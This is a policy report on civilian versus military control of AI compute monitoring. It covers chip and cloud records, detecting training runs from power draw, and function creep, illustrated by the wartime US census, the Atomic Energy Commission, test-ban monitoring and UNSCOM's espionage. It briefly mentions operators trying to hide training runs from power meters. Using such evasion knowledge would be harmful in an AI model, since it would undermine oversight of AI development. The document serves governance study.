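# Civilian and military control of AI compute monitoring

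## What compute monitoring records and which agencies could run it

Compute monitoring means collecting information on who owns the chips that train artificial intelligence (AI), where the chips are, who rents them and how large a job they are running. Governments became interested in the early 2020s, mostly through trade departments and other civilian agencies, and usually gave safety or export control as the reason. The information is also useful to armed forces and intelligence services, which have obtained civilian records before. How much a security agency would gain from compute monitoring depends on what the records contain.

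### Chips, data centres and training runs

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) says GPUs are widely used in AI because they can do many calculations at the same time, which traditional processors cannot. Google and Amazon design their own chips for the same work, and all of these chips are called AI accelerators. One computer holds several accelerators, and many linked computers make a cluster. A data centre is the building or group of buildings that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling.

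A developer trains a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference between this total and a chip's speed with Nvidia's A100, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week of continuous work. Some laws set thresholds in total FLOP, such as the EU's threshold of 10^25.

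Compute is easier to monitor than algorithms or training data, which are easy to copy and hard to see. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: training needs physical facilities that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. The supply chain also depends on very few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML makes all the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. Ownership is concentrated too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

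Large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 96 AI data centres, which together have 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing alone. Coverage of smaller sites is much thinner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but the data centres identified from public sources house only 15% of them. Satellite images reliably reveal facilities above roughly 10 megawatts, because their cooling plant looks unusual for buildings of their size. At about 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment is the same as a hospital's or a supermarket's. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

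A monitor also has to tell training from other work, such as answering users' queries or simulating the climate. Training runs in synchronised steps, which produce a regular pattern in the building's power draw. In April 2026 Ansari found no published study that measured how often power readings raise false alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham have since measured this on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). They found that a fairly modest meter identifies most training runs with few false alarms, even against most of the ways an operator might try to hide them. Nobody has yet shown this at real sites where the operator is trying to cheat.

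### One training run as a record

A monitoring system could record five kinds of information: who owns the chips, where they are, who the customer is, how big the run is, and what the workload contains. The owner and the customer are often different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from cloud providers.

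Cloud providers already hold much of this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on interviews with people in the industry. Providers hold names, billing addresses, bank details and IP addresses, some of which a customer can fake. They also hold the type of hardware and the hours of use, which a customer can hardly alter because the bill depends on them. They record power consumption and network traffic to keep the service running, and some also log how hard each chip is working. By design, they normally cannot inspect the customer's code and data.

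Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip is rated at 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, and the developer achieves 40% of that rating in practice (its utilisation). Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the run comes to:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The provider's invoice would list 21.6 million chip-hours. At $1.80 per chip-hour, a price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024 and considered optimistic, the bill would be about $39 million. The site would draw around 10 megawatts, which is at the limit of what satellites can detect.

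This is not a large run by 2026 standards. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the data centre with the most computing power in Epoch AI's list, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and could finish it in under a day at the same utilisation. The biggest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

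Three of the four numbers in the calculation come from the invoice and the chip's data sheet. Only utilisation requires observing the chips in use, and for some purposes the regulator can do without it. The run would reach 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP at full utilisation, and it would pass 10^25 at any utilisation above 13%. So the invoice alone is enough to show that the run almost certainly crossed the EU's threshold and could not have reached 10^26, as long as the rated speed holds for the number format the developer used. A safety regulator needs little data if it only has to know which side of a threshold a run falls on, but other questions require more.

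| Field | Entry for the example run | Value to a safety regulator | Value to a military analyst or targeting officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip ownership | A cloud company with 10,000 accelerators | Whom to ask for records; whether chips are missing from the count | The national stock of compute and who controls it |
| Location | One address, 10 megawatts | Where to send an inspector | Coordinates, and the power supply the site depends on |
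| Customer identity | An AI developer and its owners | Who must test the model and report on it | Whether a defence ministry or its contractor uses the site |
| Size of run | 21.6 million chip-hours, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, start and end dates | Whether the run crosses a legal threshold | How fast a rival can mobilise compute, and when a new model is due |
| Content of workload | Code, training data, settings | Whether the training data include dangerous material | What the model is for, and methods worth stealing |

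The two right-hand columns describe the same entries, which is an old problem in arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a deal is workable only if monitoring reveals enough to catch cheating but not so much that the monitoring side gains a serious military advantage. If no level of access meets both conditions, there is no deal. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) gives the example of a state that must reveal where its bases are to prove that a weapon is absent from them.

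*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to AI compute. Monitoring meant only to check whether a run stayed under a threshold may also reveal where a country's computing bottlenecks lie, which facilities do national-security work and how a laboratory organises its experiments. A series of summary reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's research, and patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing base is. Daley adds that the monitored side must also account for what better software will one day extract from stored data. These are arguments about what a capable adversary could infer, and no one has tested them with real monitoring data.

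The targeting officer's interest is less speculative. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged, possibly by a drone that hit nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls this the first documented time that a military operation deliberately targeted commercial data centres. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, concluded that cloud computing depends on buildings in fixed places, which drones can hit.

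For big sites, the address is probably the least valuable entry in the record. Companies announce many of their locations, and others appear in permits and news reports, though the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cautions that lists drawn from such sources vary in completeness and accuracy. Customer identity and workload matter more because they help determine whether a site is a lawful target. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre becomes one if its present or future use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. If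 so, Iran lacked the kind of information that a customer register contains.

The register could also protect a site. If it were trustworthy and listed only civilian users, such as banks and delivery apps, it would strengthen the presumption that the building is civilian. Even one entry for a defence ministry would weaken that presumption for every other user there because, according to Just Security, the United States and Israel consider the whole of such a building a target if part of it is used by the military.

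### Bodies that could hold the record

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements in detail but leave open who would operate the monitoring system. Six kinds of body could plausibly operate it, and an example of each already exists.

In the United States, the obvious candidate is a trade regulator, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls on AI chips. Another is a standards institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of the Commerce Department. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes the AI Safety Institute that NIST received in 2023 to develop evaluation standards. In June 2025 the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. Police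 forces have experience with similar records. Britain's National Crime Agency, for example, receives the reports that banks must make about suspicious customers. Among intelligence agencies, the natural example is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The armed forces also have monitoring bodies, such as the US Air Force Technical Applications Center, which operates sensors that detect foreign nuclear tests. Internationally, most proposals cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

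The categories overlap. The NSA is both an intelligence agency and a military one, because it is part of the Defense Department. BIS is civilian, but the chip controls it enforces are meant largely to limit the military capabilities of rival states, as Sastry and colleagues note. "Civilian" describes who runs a system and who answers for it, so a civilian system may have a military purpose from the start.

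### How control passes to a security agency

A civilian monitoring system can come under military or intelligence control in three ways: transfer, sharing and dependence.

Transfer means changing the operator, for example if a legislature or president moves the chip register from BIS to the NSA. This normally takes a law or an order, so outsiders can see it happen and object.

Under data sharing, BIS keeps the register, its staff and its stated mission, but sends a copy of the register to an intelligence agency, either routinely or on request. The chip owners and cloud customers may never find out. The copy is very hard to take back, and the agency can combine it with satellite images and intercepted messages that BIS never had.

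Dependence is the subtlest of these. The operator stays in place and may even keep its data to itself, but it cannot do its job without a security agency's staff, money or expertise. Compute monitoring seems especially prone to this. A civilian office can handle the paperwork for declared chips, but the methods that Koopmanschap and Barten list for finding undeclared ones include satellite surveillance, signals intelligence and human sources, in which intelligence services have most of the experience. Daley likewise expects intelligence agencies to carry out part of any such agreement, alongside export-control authorities and the companies themselves. A civilian agency that relies on tips it cannot check has given up some control over whom it investigates, whatever its statute provides.

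The usual name for such changes is function creep. A summary of *Function creep and privacy*, in the repository of the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, distinguishes two forms: adding new functions to a system built for another purpose, and linking its data to a system with a different function. Linking closely matches sharing. Dependence fits neither form very well, since the system's functions and data can stay unchanged.

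*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's ...". The definition is meant to separate creep from ordinary innovation, since useful systems often acquire new uses. In function creep, each step looks like a continuation of what the system already does, but the steps eventually change what kind of system it is without anyone having debated the change. A chip register might first add the customer's name, then keep entries for ten years instead of two, then answer queries from customs officers and finally from a military command. An open vote in parliament to hand the register to the army would not count as creep under this definition, because the change would be noticeable, though it might still be a bad idea.

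The standard safeguard is purpose limitation, a legal or technical rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another. The best-known version is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but that covers only personal data, not a company's stock of chips, so a compute register would need its own rule. That rule would address sharing most directly. It would do little to prevent a transfer, because whoever can pass a law to move the register can usually change its purpose in the same law, and it would do very little about dependence.

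This report uses well-documented historical cases of civilian data and monitoring coming into military or intelligence use, starting with the US census in 1942. These cases can show how a transfer, an exchange of data or a dependence comes about, and sometimes what stopped one, but not how often it happens, because historians have little to write about a register that no security agency was involved with.

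## Census records and atomic energy in the United States, 1940–1954

In the 1940s, two civilian agencies of the US government controlled resources that the armed forces wanted. The Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, collected answers from households and businesses for statistics, and a law barred it from passing them on. Security agencies obtained some of this data. After the war, Congress transferred the Army's bomb programme to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which continued to make bombs.

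### The promise behind the 1940 census

Most of what historians know about the wartime census comes from the archival work of Margo Anderson, a historian, and William Seltzer, a statistician. In *Discussion*, their 2006 reply to an article on the Census Bureau's conduct, they describe the confidentiality rule in force in 1940, which dated from 1929. The bureau could use the answers only for statistics, only its sworn employees could see individual forms, and nobody could use the information to the detriment of the person it concerned.

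Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, describe how President Taft proclaimed before the 1910 census that answering could harm no one. However, the statute of the time protected only business data. During the First World War, officials argued that a proclamation did not have the force of law, and they used individual answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. The 1929 law extended the statutory protection to individuals.

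The new rule stayed in force for more than two years despite opposition. In late 1939 the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies drafted an amendment to open individual census forms to the FBI, naval intelligence and army intelligence. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, explained that the Census Bureau kept refusing his requests. The census director, William Lane Austin, led the opposition to the amendment. The administration dropped the idea because it might reduce responses to the 1940 census and lose votes in an election year.

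In early 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J.C. Capt, began working for the same change within days. His bill passed the Senate but stalled in the House. Four days after Pearl Harbor he proposed an executive order, and when that failed he arranged for an amendment to the Second War Powers bill. The amendment became section 1402 of the Act, which was approved on 27 March 1942, according to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Statistical Confidentiality and Human Rights*. Section 1402 allowed the Commerce Secretary to give any record in the department to any agency whose head requested it in writing for the conduct of the war.

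### Tables that named nobody

By March 1942 the bureau had been helping the Army for months, as Seltzer and Anderson (2001) describe in *The Dark Side of Numbers*. It published its first special figures on people of Japanese ancestry two days after Pearl Harbor. In January it gave West Coast military authorities counts for each census tract (roughly a neighbourhood). In late February it sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior statisticians, to San Francisco to work on the removal. It also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block.

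The figures did not identify anyone, but they showed which blocks to go to, as Kenneth Prewitt, a later census director, pointed out in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*. Seltzer and Anderson call such tables mesodata, meaning statistics for areas small enough that officials can use them in operations on the ground. A single count may be enough for a village, while a city needs a count for every tract or block.

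The Army acknowledged that General DeWitt's staff used census figures to estimate how many people they would have to move, and that they mapped where those people lived. DeWitt (1943), in *Final Report, Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast, 1942*, counted 110,442 people removed in fewer than ninety operating days. According to the Densho Encyclopedia's *Final Report, Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast, 1942 (book)*, researchers discovered in the 1980s that someone had doctored the report before the government's court cases. The doctoring undermines the report's case for military necessity more than its description of the planning.

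It is hard to say how much the tables added to the harm. DeWitt credited Japanese Americans with complying with the orders, so the Army did not have to track most of them down. The tables probably made the operation faster and better organised, but the Army might well have gone ahead without them. A federal commission later concluded that military necessity had not justified the removal, and blamed race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. Hoover, whose agency had wanted the census forms, was among those who doubted the case for mass removal at the time.

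DeWitt's daily count of people in the Army's temporary camps begins on 21 March 1942, six days before section 1402 became law, and the President did not issue the regulations for using that section until 9 May. The bureau made its best-documented contribution to the removal while the 1929 rule was still in force, so the suspension of confidentiality does not explain it.

### The names released in 1943

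For decades the Census Bureau maintained that it had never handed over names. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that Anderson and Seltzer disproved this in 2007. The bureau had no record of a release, so they searched the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, whose office handled letters between departments. They found that on 4 August 1943 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, whose department included the Secret Service, had requested the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau complied within seven days, and its memos carry Capt's initials.

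The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say* puts the number of people on the list at 76, and HeraldNet puts it at 79. The official reason for the request was a threat to President Roosevelt that a man of Japanese ancestry had allegedly made on a train 17 months earlier. By the time of the request, the man had been in hospital with schizophrenia. According to Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, the researchers' view was that the bureau broke no law because section 1402 permitted the release.

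Seltzer reasonably guessed from the quick reply that there was a well-established procedure, but the two researchers found no similar list for any other part of the country. They found five later requests from law-enforcement or surveillance agencies, none about Japanese Americans. It remained unclear whether the Secret Service had watched anyone on the list.

The biggest open question is whether the bureau gave out names on the West Coast. In February 1942 the New York Times reported that officials wanted census data to find people who had evaded removal. The month before, Capt had told his advisory committee that he would help the defence authorities check individuals. But Anderson and Seltzer had also published evidence that suggested the bureau did not give out names there, and in 2006 they considered the matter unsettled.

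One reason for the uncertainty is that Executive Order 9157, which contained the regulations for section 1402, required agencies to send the Budget Bureau copies of their requests only if the information was "of a statistical character". Agencies that wanted names for surveillance did not have to send copies, so the most sensitive requests left the fewest records.

### Company records

Business returns resemble a chip register more closely than household forms do, because they show which company runs which plant and how much it produces. The Census Bureau also shared business returns far more freely than household forms. Anderson and Seltzer documented nine cases of such sharing between August 1942 and November 1945. Five involved mailing lists, and the rest involved production figures for individual plants. The requests came from agencies including the War Production Board, the Agriculture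 Department and the Treasury, which wanted addresses for its war-bond posters.

The true number was much higher. In August 1942 Stuart Rice, the Budget Bureau official responsible for statistics, listed at least 31 requests made since May, about one every three days. As the exchanges became routine, agencies often bypassed the Commerce Secretary and contacted census officials directly. Businesses seem to have accepted this as part of the war effort. Anderson and Seltzer describe no company that was harmed, but they had not traced the data through the files of the agencies that received it.

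Another 1942 law, the Federal Reports Act, did not expire with the war and had longer effects. It let agencies share data under certain conditions, mainly so that companies would not have to fill in the same form twice. Antitrust lawyers at the Justice Department argued that the act entitled them to companies' confidential returns, and in 1958 they forced the Bureau of Mines to open its files. This use of the act fits Koops's definition of function creep better than section 1402 does, because Congress had openly debated the wartime suspension, whereas hardly anyone expected a law meant to reduce paperwork to help prosecutors.

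### Title 13 and the Arab ancestry tables

Section 1402 lapsed at the end of March 1947, and the 1929 rule applied again. Its first test came within months, when the Munitions Board, which planned military procurement, asked for confidential returns from the census of manufactures. Agencies had routinely received this sort of data during the war. This time, after long consultations, the departments agreed that the bureau would release a company's return only if the company waived confidentiality.

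In 1954 the confidentiality rule became part of Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the census. As the Brennan Center for Justice explains, the bureau may not disclose answers in a form that identifies anyone, other agencies may not use census data for non-statistical purposes such as immigration enforcement, and officials who misuse the data face criminal penalties.

Tables that name nobody remained outside the core of that protection. In 2002 and 2003 the bureau gave homeland-security officials figures on people of Arab ancestry from the 2000 census, some broken down by postal code. This was lawful, and a bureau official told Scientific American that the figures were already public. The Department of Homeland Security said it wanted them to choose languages for airport signs, an explanation Anderson and Seltzer dismissed as "patently absurd". They did not know what the department really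 wanted the tables for, or show that anyone was harmed. The affair did lose the government some trust. A Muslim civil-rights advocate told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that many Arab and Muslim Americans suspected officials of violating their privacy.

The census case shows that a statute can be suspended in an emergency, but the emergency explains only part of what happened. The law protected names but did not restrict small-area tables, and the director responsible for defending it campaigned against it. Still, it kept census records from the FBI for two years and took effect again when the wartime provision expired. A compute register would be harder to protect with a rule against naming anyone, because a few companies own most AI chips and a table of chips by county could identify a single data centre and its owner.

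### Who would control the atom

The Army had built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, named after its House and Senate sponsors, to put the programme under a new commission. The bill would have allowed military officers to sit on the commission and run its daily work, and would have set heavy penalties for leaking secrets. The House Military Affairs Committee heard testimony from Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led wartime research, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project.

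According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb saw the bill's military oversight as a danger to future research. Bush and Conant supported the bill, but other scientists' campaign against it helped to stop it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a full-time, all-civilian commission.

Senator Arthur Vandenberg then proposed an amendment to give the armed forces a formal say. His first version would have let a board of officers review anything it thought relevant to national defence. After public protests, he limited the board's review to military applications, and the board became the Military Liaison Committee. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946. The House passed it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, according to the encyclopedia entry *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and President Truman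 signed it on 1 August.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* divided the work as follows.

| Part of the Act | What civilians received | What the military kept |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation (section 2) | Five civilian commissioners, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent | An officer heads the Division of Military Application; the Military Liaison Committee advises |
| Plants and materials (sections 4 and 5) | Ownership of fissionable material and of nearly all plants that produce it | No ownership |
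| Weapons (section 6) | Research on bombs and their manufacture, with the President's consent at least once a year | Bombs or material whenever the President orders delivery; permission to make weapons if the President grants it |
| Existing property (section 9) | The Manhattan Project's laboratories and plants | Whatever the President does not transfer |
| Information (section 10) | The power to decide what anyone may publish | Consultation on weapons information |

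The Atomic Energy Commission had to consult the Military Liaison Committee and keep it informed about anything the committee considered a military application, but the committee had no veto. If its officers objected to a decision, they could appeal to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, who could take the matter to the President, an elected civilian, for a final decision.

Section 6 of the Atomic Energy Act gave the President even more discretion, by letting him direct the commission to hand weapons over to the armed forces. The civilian commission could therefore keep the bomb from the armed forces only as long as the President wanted it to. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that people often cite the Act as the only statutory basis for the President's authority to launch nuclear weapons, although it does not mention their use.

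Congress gave the programme to civilians but kept most of the Army's secrecy. Section 10 created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material to generate power. Unlike ordinary government secrets, which an official has to classify, restricted data were secret from the moment they existed, even if a private scientist had produced them. They stayed secret until the commission decided that publishing them would do no harm. Passing them on with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. The restrictions also shut out Britain and Canada, which had contributed to the wartime project.

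### What the commission did

Critics often describe the commission as a civilian body that spent most of its effort on weapons, and its early record supports them. According to the encyclopedia entry *United States Atomic Energy Commission*, its first chairman, David Lilienthal, wanted to give high priority to peaceful uses, especially power plants, but coal was cheap and the electricity industry was not interested. The first test of an experimental hydrogen bomb took place on 1 November 1952, while work on the first experimental nuclear power plant started only in 1954. These milestones strongly suggest that weapons came first, although they do not show how the commission divided its budget.

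Weapons work was part of the commission's mission from the start. The declaration of policy that opens the 1946 Act makes peaceful development subject to the "paramount objective" of common defence and security, and Congress put civilians in charge of a weapons programme. The commission's history is good evidence that civilian leadership does not make an agency's work civilian, but it is weaker evidence about an agency that only keeps records and builds no weapons, which is the kind most proposals for a civilian compute authority describe.

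Although the Atomic Energy Commission had its own experts, laboratories and plants, it depended on the military as its most important customer. A compute regulator that owned all its data and employed its own experts could similarly come to depend on defence agencies if they became the main users of its reports.

In 1954 Congress replaced the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 with a law that let private companies own reactors under licence. The new law kept the category of restricted data and the separate offences of communicating, receiving and tampering with such data.

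## Arms-control monitoring and national intelligence services, 1958–2003

The Atomic Energy Commission made American nuclear weapons, but the Air Force was responsible for detecting foreign ones. In August 1948 it set up a secret office, later renamed the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), which detected the first Soviet nuclear test a year later. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban, and the kinds of sensor used to detect foreign tests gained a second use in checking whether other countries kept a treaty. Since then arms-control inspectors have often relied on intelligence services for equipment, staff and tips, and intelligence services have sometimes used inspections for their own purposes.

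### A secret network and an open one

AFTAC's sensors picked up pressure waves in the air and tremors in the ground, and its aircraft collected radioactive dust and gases. AFTAC had to do much of this on other countries' territory. Burr, in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System [AEDS]*, uses declassified files to show that many host governments, but not all, knew about the equipment and agreed to it. In 1961 US officials discussed monitoring French tests in Algeria from Libya without telling the Libyans, though Burr could not establish whether AFTAC went ahead. Where a government might refuse, AFTAC could put an air sampler the size of a refrigerator inside a US embassy. In Argentina its planes, disguised as weather flights, measured gases from plutonium production. The Air Force did not admit until 1975 that AFTAC ran the network.

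The open network grew out of the test-ban talks. According to the historian Barth, American and Soviet scientists in the late 1950s disagreed along national lines about what the instruments could detect and how to interpret the data. Seismic stations around the world also used different instruments, which made their records hard to compare. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for a World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network through VELA Uniform, its new research programme on underground explosions.

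The Commerce Department's Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency, installed and managed this network. It set up 123 stations, mostly at institutions that already studied earthquakes, according to National Academies Press' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*. Every station had the same six seismometers and stamped a calibration pulse on each record, so researchers could compare records from different continents. An office in Washington copied the records onto microfilm and distributed them. Seismologists used them to work out which way the rock had moved in an earthquake, and the share of inconsistent results fell from about 20% to less than 1%. The data became a large part of the evidence for plate tectonics and also helped detect and identify nuclear explosions.

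*Seismograph diplomacy* reports that the US government presented the network to participating countries as an advance in basic science and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose. The deception seems to have done the hosts little harm, since they could read the same records as the Americans. It would have mattered more if the instruments had recorded something about the hosts themselves.

Civilian operation and open data kept the network from becoming secret, but it still depended on military funding. In the late 1960s the Pentagon lost interest, and its VELA Uniform program, which had contributed about $9 million, withdrew. The network cost less than $1 million a year to operate, but the civilian agencies could not find the money. It nearly failed before the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, provided part of the budget. By the mid-1970s three-quarters of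 the stations had gone five years without a maintenance visit.

### The test-ban treaty's monitoring system

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has 179 parties but is not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, had nevertheless certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities in its International Monitoring System by February 2026, according to a CTBTO statement (2026).

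The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO 2023) provides for 170 seismic stations, 80 that sample the air for radioactive material, 60 that detect low-frequency sound in the atmosphere and 11 that detect sound in the oceans, as well as laboratories. The host country owns and operates each station, while the CTBTO supervises the system and pays most of the running costs of the main stations. Because a host could be tempted to tamper with the data, it must let the CTBTO check the equipment, and the stations digitally sign the data they send.

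All the data go to a centre in Vienna, which must give every member equal access to them, both raw and processed. An intelligence service therefore gains no privileged access by helping to run the system. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, computers produce a first list of events within an hour, and analysts issue a reviewed bulletin within two days.

Equal access works for a seismic network because a seismometer reveals little about its host beyond ground motion. Compute records reveal much more, and an international register that shared everything with all its members would give each government every other country's customer lists.

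### Who decides whether a country cheated

The CTBTO's analysts locate events and screen out those that look natural, but the treaty leaves the final judgement to each state. This is partly because seismic and acoustic waves cannot reliably show whether an explosion was nuclear, and the radioactive traces that could prove it may take weeks to reach a station, if they arrive at all. Governments also have their own evidence. The treaty lets them use satellites and other national sensors within international law and base requests for on-site inspections on the findings. After the quarrels of the late 1950s, it would also have been hard to get governments to accept a verdict from a panel of international experts.

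In February 2026 a US official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The CTBTO confirmed that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Its system can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so it said it could not determine their cause from its data alone. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a signal and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. On-site inspections might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force.

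The CTBTO kept its reputation for neutrality by refusing to guess, but the public had only one government's accusation and another's denial. An AI agreement that left judgement to its members would have the same weakness, and the countries with the best intelligence services would most influence what others believed.

### Military data centres and tsunami warnings

Each member of the test-ban system chooses a national data centre to receive and study the data. Most are civilian. Ireland's is in a research institute, according to DIAS's *National Data Centre (NDC) for Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO)*, and Norway's is NORSAR. But Britain's is at AWE Blacknest, part of the organisation that makes the country's nuclear warheads, and AFTAC runs the American one.

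AFTAC was the natural choice because it already had the expertise and, according to its parent unit, the 16th Air Force, more than 3,600 sensors of its own. According to a US Air Force contract notice, the American centre combines treaty data with readings from AFTAC's network and the US Geological Survey, shares data with outside researchers, and forwards data to a classified processing system.

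Under the treaty, a state may use information it receives in confidence only in connection with its treaty rights and duties, but the CTBTO cannot check what happens inside a national data centre. The risk is small here because AFTAC's job, looking for nuclear tests, is also the treaty's purpose. With compute data, an agency's purposes could easily differ from the treaty's. For example, an agency could receive a customer list to check a training limit and then use it to choose targets for hacking.

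The CTBTO also depends partly on AFTAC, which contributes six of its own seismic stations. *CTBTO Executive Secretary visits AFTAC* (Romano, 2022) quotes the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, as telling AFTAC's staff that his organisation would not be where it is without them. But six stations out of 170 give the Air Force little control over what the CTBTO can detect. The United States benefits in return, because the treaty's stations cover places that its own network does not.

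The system gained a civilian use after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. Seventy-eight of its stations had detected the earthquake, and data reached several affected countries in near-real time, but members had made no arrangement for sending data to tsunami warning centres. India, one of the countries worst hit, had not signed the treaty and received no data. In March 2005 the members agreed to a trial of sending data to the centres.

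The Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning* describes several governments' concerns. Some read the treaty as restricting the data to member governments. Others worried that the CTBTO would become a disaster-warning service. Brazil and Argentina objected that the United States would get data around the clock without ratifying the treaty. In response, the members limited the data to tsunami warning and to recipients that UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, had recognised. They also specified that the new work must not distract the CTBTO from verification.

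The trial became permanent. CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning* reports that 23 warning centres in 22 countries had signed agreements by December 2025, and credits the data with giving up to three minutes' extra lead time. The members debated this added function, wrote down its limits and tested it first, so it was hardly function creep in Koops's sense. Because nobody had reason to fear a tsunami centre, the change was also easier to agree on than a new military use would have been.

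### UNSCOM and the hidden antennas

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had a much more intrusive job. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to verify that Iraq destroyed its longer-range missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. Iraq concealed part of its programmes, and UNSCOM had no satellites or codebreakers to find what was hidden. The United States was one of the main governments that lent it experts and equipment.

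During one of UNSCOM's first inspections in Iraq, in 1991, American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM, told the Washington Post years later that he had reacted strongly and stopped the practice. But he still needed American help, and in the mid-1990s UNSCOM began eavesdropping on the Iraqi units that were hiding weapons.

*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial radio scanners to record coded messages, which couriers took to Britain, Israel and the United States for interpretation. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation. The forces that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so any recording that might lead inspectors to a weapon could also help someone find him. One US official told Gellman that this overlap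 made it impossible to separate the two subjects when gathering intelligence.

UNSCOM lost more control in 1998, when its inspectors provided cover for a US interception operation. Time reported that in March an operative from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Iraq as part of an UNSCOM team. According to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*, a US device then sent intercepted messages by satellite to the NSA, which passed only some of them back to UNSCOM.

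A second operation used UNSCOM's camera network but did nothing for the commission. By the mid-1990s UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi factories and research sites, eventually covering more than 300 sites, and inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who built and serviced the relays were intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the relays that could intercept microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops, and had placed some relays near important junctions of the military network.

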